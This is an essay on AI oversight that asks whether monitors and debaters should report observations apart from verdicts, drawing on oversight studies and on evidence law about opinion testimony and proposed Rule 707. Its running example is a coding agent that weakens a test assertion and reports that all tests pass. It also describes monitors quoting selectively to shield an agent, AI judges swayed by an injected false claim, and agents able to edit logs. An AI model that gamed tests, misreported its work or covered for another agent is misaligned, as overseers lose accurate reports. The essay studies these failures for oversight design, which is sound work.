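# Separating Observations from Conclusions in Reports by AI Monitors and Debaters

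## What the proposal asks of monitors and debaters

Companies that build and use AI increasingly rely on some AI systems to check the work of others. The checking system reads what the other system produced and reports to an overseer, the person or trusted AI model who must decide whether the work is acceptable. One proposal for making these reports more reliable is to separate observations from conclusions. Observations are statements the overseer can check against the record without accepting the reporter's reasoning. Conclusions are what the reporter infers from the observations. The most important conclusion is the verdict, the reporter's answer to the question the overseer has to decide. Stricter forms of the proposal delay the verdict or omit it.

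Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, to fix a failing Python test that checks whether a computed total equals 40. The agent's log shows that it changed one line of the test from `assertEqual(total, 40)` to `assertTrue(total)` and then reported that all tests pass. The new line accepts any number except zero, so the agent's report may be literally true while the program still computes the wrong total.

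Suppose two AI systems read that log. One writes only "the agent cheated," which gives an overseer an answer they can't check without opening the log. The other quotes only the changed line and the final message. The overseer can find both quotations in the log within seconds, but has to know what `assertTrue` does and work out what the change means.

The case is invented, but two 2026 papers on coding agents describe the same behaviour. *The Verification Horizon*, which covers how to reward these agents, counts weakened assertions as tampering with the test oracle, the part of a test that defines a correct result. *FrogNano*, which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses detectors that treat a weakened test as a final signal of reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task the score stands for. If the agent claims that tests pass but the log contains no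 passing run, the detectors record the claim without treating it as a final signal.

The word "cheated" also implies more than either quotation shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses it for an action that is out of scope or against the rules and that reaches a goal by a shortcut. Whether editing the test was out of scope depends on what the developer allowed, and the 40 may have been a mistake. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent, which readers would be unlikely to guess from a three-word report.

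### Why the overseer needs a report at all

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of limited human supervision when training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs.

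Bodkin and colleagues think people will run out of attention for checking AI work long before they lose the ability to check it. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A competent developer with an afternoon to read one log would catch the altered test, but probably not if there were hundreds of logs to read. People can also miss errors in the logs they do read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who checked an agent's work from a long display of its steps missed small errors with large consequences.

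In harder cases, no amount of time would help the overseer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) requires an oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer "cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation" under review. Asking the AI to explain itself does not remove the difficulty. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that someone can read an argument they could not have produced and still not know whether to accept its claim.

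A monitor is an AI system that reads another AI's output or activity log and reports on it to an overseer. AISI built one for its security tests that labels whole runs and single actions as cheating or not. To estimate how often it misses cases, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people had already found. A monitor can examine more than actions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things that overseers can inspect: a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its actions in the outside world and its messages to other AI systems. The altered test line is an action, so it is one of the easier things to quote.

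In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who knows less than they do and picks the winner. In the coding case, one debater would argue that the agent repaired the program and the other that it only weakened the test. (Here "judge" means the overseer, and "trial judge" means a judge in a courtroom.) To test whether the opposition between debaters helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In the version used in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge questions a single AI consultant that argues for one of two options. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the consultant argues for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time.

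The proposal fits monitors more easily than debaters. A monitor can withhold its verdict because it isn't assigned a side. A debater is assigned one, so its verdict is known before the debate begins and it can withhold only its argument.

### Three versions of the rule

In the mildest version, the overseer sees both the observations and the conclusions, each labelled as such. For the altered test, one field of the report would hold the changed line and the final message, and another would hold "the agent cheated." *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a similar form that a model uses to flag its own misbehaviour. One field takes a severity rating of low, medium or high, and another takes the evidence, which must be copied exactly and without omissions from the model's own words or actions.

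When a monitor writes a fluent paragraph that mixes inference with fact, the overseer may accept the inference without noticing it. Labelling is meant to prevent this. A separate field shows the step from the changed line to "cheated", so that someone can dispute it. But the overseer still reads the verdict, and people tend to go along with verdicts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of 71 people auditing generative AI, the auditors frequently accepted an AI detector's assessments and an AI's draft reports with little change. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI's suggestions on difficult questions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

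AI overseers also defer to stated verdicts, even when they have good evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the full record of an agent's work, along with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added one false sentence stating that a domain expert had already determined that the agent succeeded, or that it failed. Across four models and five sets of tasks, the sentence reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then overrode it to agree with the supposed expert. This is evidence against relying on labels to separate observations from conclusions, since the judges already had the observations and still deferred to the expert's supposed verdict.

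Another result from the same experiments supports the proposal more directly. When Brown and colleagues varied the wording for one of the models, a note stating that the agent had made a certain kind of error moved the judge far more than an instruction to check for that error. A monitor that points to a line in the log may therefore do less damage when it is wrong than a monitor that states what the line proves. The experiments don't match this case exactly, because the false note came with no observations and usually cited a human expert. Attributing the note to an earlier AI judge weakened the effect, but it remained substantial.

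If the trouble is deference, one remedy is to show the monitor's verdict later. The overseer reads the changed line and the final message, records a decision, and only then learns that the monitor thinks the agent cheated. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in decision aids, called "cognitive forcing", in which users must make their own prediction before they see the system's. The delay may matter even more for AI overseers, since any text in a model's input can influence what it writes next. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines what happens when a score from an earlier evaluation stays in view. It tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning as remedies on one model and task, and neither reduced the bias. If that holds more widely, telling an overseer to disregard a verdict is a poor substitute for withholding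 it until the overseer has decided. The overseer can still defer to the verdict after seeing it, but the recorded first decision makes the change visible.

In the strictest version, a monitor or debater reports only evidence, such as the changed line and the final message, and gives no reasoning. The aim is to stop it from winning through clever reasoning, as some debaters have. *Writeup*, a progress report on early debate experiments, describes dishonest debaters in free-form debates who dodged precise questions and steered the story away from their weak points. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Some debates gave one side more jargon, more words, fallacies or an anchoring early claim. Although the facts of the story stayed the same, judgments moved 8.6 percentage points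 towards that side, whether or not it was right. The study used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI model, so the figure applies to rhetoric selected because it seemed likely to persuade.

Those debates also show that the strict version still allows selective reporting. Each began with a round in which the debaters presented facts without interpreting them or accusing anyone, and each debater presented the facts that favoured its own side. Holland and colleagues point out more generally that a debater that says only true things still chooses which true things to say, how to frame them and in what order. A monitor trying to protect the coding agent could quote "all tests pass", leave out the changed line, and still comply with a ban on conclusions.

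An overseer may also have every relevant observation and not know what to conclude from them. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log alone can raise a suspicion but cannot establish a finding, such as whether someone's authority was valid when they used it. To establish that, the record must also show which legal category an event belongs to and how it relates to other events. Similarly, the changed line proves that the agent edited a test, but it proves a breach only if the overseer also knows that the test was off limits at the time. An evidence-only report would have to include the instruction that put the test off limits, and recognising that the instruction is relevant already requires the monitor to reason.

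Warren and colleagues describe a related approach, called evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. It would help an overseer who does not know what `assertTrue` does. But somebody has to sort the evidence into "for" and "against", so the report still includes some of the reporter's reasoning even though it leaves out the verdict.

### The suggestion from evidence law

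Courts have long restricted what people may say to a decision-maker, and Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed learning from them. His post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* starts from the observation that trials, like AI debates, present opposing arguments to a human who must make a high-stakes decision. American federal courts admit relevant evidence by default, but the rules make many exceptions, often because the people who decide the facts are fallible and would give certain material too much weight.

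O'Keefe therefore suggested that developers could train AI debaters not to make certain types of argument, or that a mediator could screen out arguments that break the rules before the judge sees them. In the coding case, a trained debater would never write "the agent cheated", whereas a mediator would delete that sentence and pass on the quotations. Training has to work every time, including when the forbidden argument would have won. A mediator can work with debaters that have not had this training, but it has to decide which conclusions are forbidden, which gives it some of the power over the judge that the rule was supposed to take from the debaters.

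O'Keefe's exceptions concern evidence of a person's character, out-of-court statements, and attacks on a witness's credibility through past convictions or religious beliefs. His examples do not include limits on witnesses' opinions, the legal rules most similar to this proposal. The proposal extends his general method to conclusions.

A commenter on the post liked the parallel but questioned whether the rules of evidence evolved towards finding the truth. They might have evolved to serve the legal system's purposes, whose relation to truth is complicated, and the people who changed the rules might have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth-seeking is the stated aim of these rules and explains most of them, including the very low bar for admitting evidence. He said the law mostly pursues its other aims elsewhere, for instance through time limits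 on lawsuits. He conceded that some rules of evidence are exceptions, such as the confidentiality of talks between lawyer and client, but noted that courts read them narrowly because they get in the way of the truth.

That is a decent answer about what the rules are for, but it does not address the commenter's other worry, that sincere rule-makers may have misjudged how jurors think. Legal history cannot settle that. A newsletter entry posted under the piece called the idea sensible but warned that rules specialised for deciding guilt may not suit the questions people want AI debates to answer.

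### What evidence there is

No known study tests the whole proposal. A full test would compare all three versions with an ordinary report, using the same logs and overseers, and would include cases where the monitor is wrong or selects its facts dishonestly. In the closest partial test, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters over-relied on an AI's judgment when they saw it with evidence and reasoning, but not when they saw evidence alone. Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels would try to reach findings from bare logs or from richer records, but has not reported results.

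The case for and against the proposal rests on three bodies of evidence gathered for other reasons. Courts have long tried to separate observations from conclusions through rules on opinion testimony, meaning a witness's statement of what he or she infers, but whether this helps has seldom been measured. Experiments with mock jurors do measure what happens when an expert holds back a conclusion, but the experts and listeners are all human. The remaining experiments give human and AI overseers AI-written evidence, arguments and reports. They come closest to the setting the proposal addresses, but each tests only part of the proposal.

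## How courts limit opinion testimony

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, have traditionally applied a rule similar to the strictest version of the proposal. Witnesses report what they perceived and leave the inferences to whoever decides the facts, often a jury. For example, a neighbour can testify that she saw a man climb out of a window carrying a television, but not that he was a burglar.

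Lawyers usually defend the rule with two arguments. The first is that a witness's opinion doesn't help jurors, who can draw the inference themselves once they know the facts, and that it might mislead them. The second is that a witness who draws inferences usurps the jury's role. The first argument implies that a court should admit opinions that do help, but the second implies that it should exclude opinions however helpful they are.

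Even the traditional rule had exceptions. Courts let ordinary witnesses say that someone was drunk, that a car was going fast or that a stranger looked about forty. People form such judgments without conscious reasoning, and most would struggle to list the observations behind them. Experts had a wider exemption because jurors can't draw their own inferences from evidence such as handwriting or DNA.

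An AI monitor resembles the neighbour when it quotes the line that the coding agent changed, but it is doing an expert's job when it explains what `assertTrue` accepts.

### Giving the court the means to check an expert

People who need an expert are badly placed to tell whether the expert is right. Scotland's Court of Session faced this problem in *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953). A householder claimed that blasting for a new sewer had damaged his house, and the city relied on an expert in the effects of shock waves. No other expert contradicted the city's expert, so the city argued that the court had to accept his conclusion.

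The court refused, and Lord Cooper, who presided, held that experts must supply "scientific criteria" by which others can test their conclusions, and that the judge or jury should then apply these to the proven facts and reach an independent judgment. He added that even an eminent scientist's bare assertion would normally carry little weight, because nobody could test it by cross-examination or appraise it independently.

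By that standard, "the agent cheated" is a poor report, but so are two quotations from the log with no explanation. An overseer who doesn't know Python also needs to know that `assertTrue(total)` passes for any number except zero. This is a general fact about the language, not an observation from the log or a conclusion about the agent. The overseer can check it in a minute by running the new line with a total of 39. Under *Davie*, a better report would therefore include the quotations and the background a reader needs to interpret them, in a form the reader can test.

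Another part of the decision applies poorly to AI monitors. The expert had referred to one section of a pamphlet, and the Court of Session disapproved of the trial judge relying on other sections. That makes sense in a trial, where nobody had been able to question the expert about those sections. But for an overseer, reading the parts of a log that the monitor left out is the most direct defence against selective quotation.

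### The American rules, part by part

The US Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, regulate opinion testimony in several separate rules. An advisory committee drafted the Rules and published notes explaining its choices, and later committees have done the same for amendments.

Under Rule 602, an ordinary witness may testify about something only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The witness's own account can be that evidence. For a monitor, the equivalent question is what it had access to. If it saw only the coding agent's final message, it could report that the agent claimed the tests passed, but not that they did.

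Under Rule 701, an ordinary witness may give an opinion if it rests on the witness's own perception, helps the jury and doesn't depend on specialised knowledge. The drafters allowed such opinions because witnesses find it hard to talk without them. They expected that lawyers would usually draw out the details, because a detailed account is more convincing than a sweeping assertion, and that cross-examination would expose a witness who had none. Trial judges could still exclude assertions that amounted to little more than taking sides. The rulemakers added the condition about specialised knowledge in 2000 to stop parties from presenting expert opinions through witnesses who didn't meet the requirements for experts.

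Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show the trial judge that four things are probably true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, the expert's methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The explicit standard of proof, "more likely than not", entered the rule in December 2023. Furman (2026), the federal trial judge who chairs the advisory committee, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight. Jurors heard a shaky opinion and decided how much to believe it, when the trial judge should first have decided whether they could hear it at all.

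In its note on the 2023 amendment, the committee explained that jurors need this protection because they may lack the expert knowledge to tell when a conclusion goes further than the method can support. It warned forensic experts in particular not to claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective. Overseers of AI face the same difficulty as jurors when they can follow a monitor's evidence but don't know how often that kind of evidence leads to a wrong verdict.

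The original note to Rule 702 describes something close to the evidence-only report. It says an expert need not give an opinion and can instead explain the relevant principles and leave the jury to apply them. The note encourages this where a lawyer thinks the jury can draw the inference unaided. But experts may also suggest the inference, so the lawyer decides whether to withhold it.

Rule 703 lets experts rely on material that a court wouldn't admit as evidence, provided that others in their field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. A law review article, *Federal Rule of Evidence 704*, quotes the example of a physician who bases a diagnosis on statements by patients and relatives, nurses' reports, hospital records and X-rays. Justia's *Rule 704* reproduces the drafters' counterexample of an "accidentologist" who uses bystanders' statements to work out where two cars collided.

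This rule can produce the reverse of an evidence-only report. When the underlying material is inadmissible, jurors usually hear the expert's conclusion without it, because they might treat the material as proof. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which a forensic expert relayed an absent analyst's statements about a drug test to jurors. Furman summarises the decision as holding that relaying such statements violates a defendant's right to confront witnesses, even when the expert offers them only to explain an opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on the analyst's report without disclosing it, though most appear to think not.

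AI oversight has no counterpart to the constitutional right, but it does raise a similar practical concern. A monitor that reads another monitor's summary instead of the log reports observations it never made. An overseer who wants to check those observations needs to trace them back to the log, however many summaries lie in between.

Rule 705 lets experts state an opinion without first giving the facts behind it, unless the trial judge orders otherwise. The other side can demand those facts on cross-examination. Under the older practice, lawyers often had to ask a long hypothetical question that recited everything the expert was supposed to assume. Critics complained that these questions wasted time, encouraged partisanship and let a lawyer sum up the case in the middle of the trial. The drafters instead relied on the opposing lawyer to ask for the facts, using disclosures made before trial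 to decide what to ask about.

Rule 705 works only if somebody asks for the grounds of an opinion. An overseer with hundreds of logs to review may never ask, and a monitor has no opposing lawyer to question it unless someone builds a system for that role. Monitors should therefore give their grounds without being asked, which is stricter than what the rule requires.

### Opinions on the ultimate issue

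In the past, courts often also barred opinions on the ultimate issue, the question the jury must answer to decide the case. The equivalent in a monitor's report is the verdict. Rule 704(a) abolished the ban. Under its current wording in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, an opinion "is not objectionable just because it embraces an ultimate issue."

The old ban was defended on the ground that opinions on the ultimate issue usurp the jury's role. The drafters' note in the United States Code's *Rule 704. Opinion on Ultimate Issue* (2010) dismisses that argument as "empty rhetoric", a phrase from John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence. It also raises a practical objection, that the ban deprived jurors of useful information and pushed witnesses into odd wording. A witness could call a defendant sane or insane but couldn't say whether he was able to tell right from wrong. Doctors who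 thought that an injury had caused an illness sometimes had to testify that it "might or could" have done so, which made them sound less sure than they were and could lose the case for lack of proof. Some courts ignored the ban when the opinion concerned intoxication, speed, handwriting or value.

Forbidding monitors to write "cheated" would probably cause similar trouble. A monitor could comply by writing that the change "might be seen as inconsistent with the purpose of the test". The overseer would still get a verdict but would know less about how confident the monitor was.

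Jurors sometimes need an expert's opinion on the ultimate issue. The legal handbook chapter *Ultimate Issue Rule* gives the example of a chemist who identifies a seized substance as cocaine. The drug's identity is an element of the crime, but jurors can't determine it by looking at the powder.

Trial judges can still exclude opinions that merely tell the jury what result to reach. The drafters compared these to the evidence of oath-helpers, people in medieval courts who swore that one side was truthful without having to know the facts. Judges can also exclude opinions that depend on legal standards nobody has explained. In the drafters' example of a disputed will, a lawyer couldn't ask whether the dead man had the "capacity to make a will", because the witness might misunderstand what the law requires. The lawyer could ask whether the man had understood what he owned and who his natural heirs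 were, and whether he could form a rational plan for leaving his property to them.

An overseer could use this technique. If the overseer asks "Did the agent cheat?", the monitor has to supply its own definition of cheating, which may not be the developer's. The overseer could instead ask whether the agent changed a file it was instructed to leave alone, and whether the test would have failed without the change. The answers are still conclusions, but each question has criteria that another reader can apply to the log.

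Other courts take much the same position on ultimate issues. In England and Wales, no rule stops an expert from giving an opinion on an ultimate issue. The Massachusetts Court System's *Section 704. Opinion on ultimate issue* (2026) says the critical question is whether the opinion satisfies the other evidence rules, such as those on unfair prejudice and expert testimony.

Congress brought back part of the ban in 1984. Two years earlier, a jury had found John Hinckley Jr. not guilty by reason of insanity after he shot President Ronald Reagan, and the verdict caused a public backlash. Rule 704(b) now prevents an expert in a criminal case from stating whether the defendant had a mental state that is part of the crime or a defence. A psychiatrist can diagnose a disorder, describe its symptoms and explain how it affects people, but can't tell the jury that the defendant was legally insane.

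Legislators wanted to end what their report called "the confusing spectacle of competing expert witnesses" who contradicted one another on the legal question. They also drew on a statement by the American Psychiatric Association, which argued that psychiatrists make a leap in logic when they move from medical concepts to legal or moral ones such as free will. The complaint about competing experts applies to AI debate, in which two experts contradict each other by design. The psychiatrists' argument about the limits of expertise gives a better reason for restricting a monitor, because a monitor may be good at recognising a weakened test but have no reliable way to tell whether the agent intended to deceive anyone.

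Pennsylvania adopted the federal rule's permission for opinions on ultimate issues but rejected Congress's exception for mental states, which Pennsylvania Code's *Pa.R.E. 704* (2013) describes as inconsistent with state law. The exception is also hard to enforce, since an expert can often convey the forbidden opinion in other words. The arguments made for it in 1984 don't establish that jurors decide better when experts withhold such opinions. Experiments with mock jurors are a better source of evidence on that question.

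So American federal law kept its flat ban for only one kind of conclusion. For other opinions, it now tests whether the opinion helps, whether its method is reliable and whether the other side can examine the grounds. This gives little support to a general rule that reports should contain only evidence, and more support to reports that state a verdict with checkable reasons. But the drafters could safely drop the ban because a trial judge screens experts before the jury hears them and an opposing lawyer challenges them afterwards. A company with neither safeguard has more reason than the drafters had to keep verdicts out.

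### Telling jurors about the marks without naming the gun

In some rulings on firearms evidence, trial judges have separated an expert's observations from the conclusion. When a gun fires, its parts leave microscopic marks on the bullet and cartridge casing. An examiner compares marks from a crime scene with marks from test shots and judges whether the same gun made both. For a long time, examiners routinely told jurors that the same gun had made both sets of marks.

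In *United States v. Green* (2005), Nancy Gertner, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, let a police examiner describe the similarities he had seen between shell casings, but didn't let him tell the jury that the match ruled out every other gun in the world. The examiner had relied mainly on subjective judgment. He said earlier comparisons informed that judgment, but he had no notes or photographs of them, so nobody could check whether his experience supported such a strong claim.

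Maryland's highest court went further in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). By four votes to three, it ordered a new trial for a man convicted of murder, because an examiner had testified without qualification that bullets from the scene came from his revolver. The majority accepted that examiners could say whether marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun, but not that the research showed they could reliably say more. One dispute was over how to count "inconclusive" answers in studies of examiners' accuracy. Error rates look very low if those answers count as correct and much higher if they count as mistakes. Developers face the same choice when they test a monitor that can answer "unclear".

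Both courts kept the observations and limited the conclusion to what the method could support. Overseers could do this more systematically, because they can test a monitor on thousands of logs with known answers. They might let it give a verdict on weakened tests if it has proved accurate on those, and restrict it to quotations when it flags something it has rarely encountered. But a limited conclusion such as "consistent with this gun" leaves out how many other guns would have left similar marks, and a juror who doesn't know may guess much too high or too low.

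### Proposed Rule 707 and evidence from machines

Courts have begun to face a version of the monitoring problem, in which an AI system produces the conclusion and no expert vouches for it. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 702's reliability test would apply if an expert relied on the same output, but it doesn't clearly apply when an ordinary witness presents it, so a party could avoid the test by not calling an expert.

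The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. As published, the rule would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if that evidence would count as expert testimony had it come from a person. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes that the proposal exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, agreed in June. Even then, Furman said, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

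The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers, whose *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

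Opponents objected to the proposed rule for different reasons. Some thought there was no problem yet to solve, and the Department of Justice believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The American Association for Justice objected that "machine-generated" was so broad that it might cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others worried that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary technical experts. The Washington Legal Foundation shared the rule's aims but argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence.

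Some commenters said courts should never admit AI output without an expert to vouch for it. Others replied that good validation tests could establish reliability just as well, and that a rule always requiring an expert might become outdated.

The committee revised the draft in response. The new text, which appears in Furman's report, covers "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It keeps Rule 702's requirements and would ordinarily make the party offering the evidence provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a trial judge could accept other proof.

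The draft note lists factors for the trial judge to consider, many of which a company could also use as a checklist when choosing a monitor. They include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like the present ones, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

Under the note, trial judges should also usually exclude the output of systems whose workings nobody can explain. A party can overcome the objection by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and by presenting, for example, validation studies that show a low error rate. Giving priority to such evidence seems right for AI monitors too. A language model's record on known cases is better evidence than its explanation of a verdict, which can be fluent but have little to do with how the model reached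 it.

Even reliable evidence can mislead jurors who can't question its source. The draft note therefore suggests that trial judges tell jurors that AI makes errors and that they shouldn't assume its output is reliable just because it came from a machine. Such a warning may be worth giving to jurors, but an explicit warning didn't help the AI judge in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to seek another round of comment on the revised draft. It wanted technology experts and others working on AI and law to examine the draft at its autumn meeting and advise on whether courts need the rule at all. Furman's report for the Standing Committee's meeting of June 3–4 listed the rule only as an information item and requested no vote on it, although Proskauer attributes the decision to hold the rule back to that meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE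 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the committee's October 15 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are fabricated images and recordings that pass for real ones. The committee's separate draft rule on deepfakes would let a party that produced enough evidence of fabrication make the other side prove that an item was more likely than not authentic. Authenticity matters for monitors too, because an exact quotation from a log is weak evidence if the agent was able to edit the log.

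The conference hasn't led to a new rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes closing the gap differently, by extending the rule against hearsay, along with its many exceptions, to statements by AI systems. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The hearsay rule would generally keep out the same testimony if the conclusion had come from a colleague. The committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody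 can cross-examine an AI process.

That objection is weaker outside a courtroom. An overseer can ask a monitor follow-up questions, run it again on the same log or give it an altered log to see whether the verdict changes. Follow-up questions are the least reliable check because the answers come from the system whose judgment is in doubt. Altering the log is closer to what Lord Cooper wanted from experts, because the overseer can see for themselves which facts the verdict depends on.

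## Where observation ends and conclusion begins

Rules on opinion testimony work only if people can tell an opinion from a fact, and some eminent American judges have doubted that they can. Learned Hand (1926), in *Central R. Co. of New Jersey v. Monahan*, called the line between the two "at best only one of degree". The jury in that case had to decide whether a sudden jolt threw a railway worker off a car as he tried to board it. The trial judge had stopped a conductor from saying whether he could have felt the jolt from where he stood. Hand thought it would have been better to let the conductor answer. He wrote that most people don't notice how much inference goes into what they perceive, so a court that insists on pure facts often garbles a witness's story or silences the witness.

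Hand also sat on the panel in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Petrone* (1950). An FBI agent had helped search a house with 510 counterfeit $10 bills on a dresser, and a defence lawyer asked him whether the owner had seemed unaware of them. The trial judge disallowed the question. The appeal judges thought this was a mistake but upheld the conviction. They said that ordinary witnesses who have to break an impression into its parts will usually either give a sincere but unreal list or be unable to say anything.

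A monitor that has to list the observations behind its verdict could go wrong in the same way. The overseer can confirm that the monitor's quotations are real, but not that they influenced the verdict.

Sometimes the conclusion is also more informative than the details. In *State v. Huxford*, an Iowa case of 1877, a witness said that the defendant "was intoxicated", and the defence argued that he should have described only the man's conduct. Judge Adams rejected this argument and quoted a New York judge, who had said that a six-year-old can tell whether a man is drunk but probably couldn't describe his behaviour well enough for others to decide.

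In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (Brennan, 1988), the US Supreme Court considered the distinction in a Navy investigator's report on a fatal training plane crash. He had divided it into findings of fact, opinions and recommendations. He listed as a fact that the engine was running at reduced power on impact, but the Court pointed out that this could just as well be an opinion, since he had presumably inferred it from clues in the wreckage. The Court declined to draw a line between fact and opinion in such reports, and told trial judges to ask whether each part was trustworthy, including the parts labelled as fact.

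### A ladder of statements

Observations and conclusions differ only in degree, but a monitor can still prefer the more specific of two statements without knowing exactly where fact ends. *Opinion Rule*, a section of a legal treatise, gives the example of a witness to a bank robbery. She could say that the robber acted as if he were insane, that he behaved bizarrely and spoke incoherently, or that he ran around naked, screaming that he was the Governor of Arkansas. Jurors who hear the last version can judge the robber's sanity for themselves. The treatise therefore treats the modern rule on ordinary witnesses as a preference for specific testimony. A trial judge strikes out "insane" so that the lawyer will ask what the witness saw. The treatise accepts that some statements, such as "the floor was slippery", lose their meaning when a witness breaks them down further.

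The statements a monitor might make about the altered test can be arranged in a similar way, starting with those closest to the log.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the overseer needs to check it | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The line `assertEqual(total, 40)` became `assertTrue(total)`. | The log | Whether both lines appear there word for word |
| Paraphrase | The agent replaced a check for 40 with a check for any number except zero. | The log and a little Python | Which sample totals each line accepts |
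| Description | The agent weakened the test. | A definition of "weakened" | Whether the new line accepts totals that the old one rejected |
| Inference about cause | The test passes only because of the edit. | A working copy of the program and the original test | Whether the original test still fails |
| Inference about intent | The agent edited the test to hide the bug. | Evidence of purpose, such as the agent's written reasoning | Nothing conclusive |
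| Verdict | The agent cheated. | The developer's instructions and a definition of cheating | Only breaches of exact rules, such as "never edit this file" |

Quotations are the easiest statements to verify, but a word-for-word match doesn't show that the monitor quoted enough of the passage, or that the agent wrote the words rather than read them in a file.

Some statements higher on the ladder are almost as easy to check. "Weakened" can mean exactly that the new test accepts everything the old one accepted and something more, even though the word sounds like an accusation. Both lines accept a total of 40, and only the new one accepts 39, so a two-line script is enough to show that the test was weakened. With complicated tests, a script can show that the new test is looser in one place but may not be able to rule out that it is stricter elsewhere.

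The claim about cause is a conclusion, because the log contains no run of the finished program against the original test. But a monitor with access to the code could restore the old line, run the test and quote the result. If the test fails, the overseer has a new observation that supports the claim. If it passes, the agent had repaired the program and the edit was unnecessary. This works only if someone has kept the code and the program behaves the same way each time.

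No such experiment can establish intent. Suppose the agent wrote, "I'll loosen this test so that it passes." Software can verify that the agent wrote this, but we would still be inferring that the sentence describes what led to the edit. The overseer may not need to know, since cheating in AISI's sense doesn't require deceptive intent. A monitor that writes that the agent made the edit "to hide the bug" is therefore adding the least checkable claim in its report, even though the verdict doesn't depend on it.

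Monitors will still need shorthand, just as a witness might say "he looked really angry" (an example from the UNC School of Government). An agent might spend 2,000 steps trying small variations on a repair that doesn't work. An overseer would learn more from "the agent was stuck" than from 2,000 quotations, and probably more than from three selected ones. The monitor can use the phrase and cite the steps it summarises, so that a doubtful reader can check any of them.

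### How conclusions get into observations

Labels don't stop a reporter from putting a conclusion among the facts. In the Navy report, one finding of fact was that the plane crashed while turning "without proper interval", meaning too close to the aircraft ahead. The opinions section then named the pilots' failure to maintain proper interval as the most probable cause, which the finding of fact had already implied.

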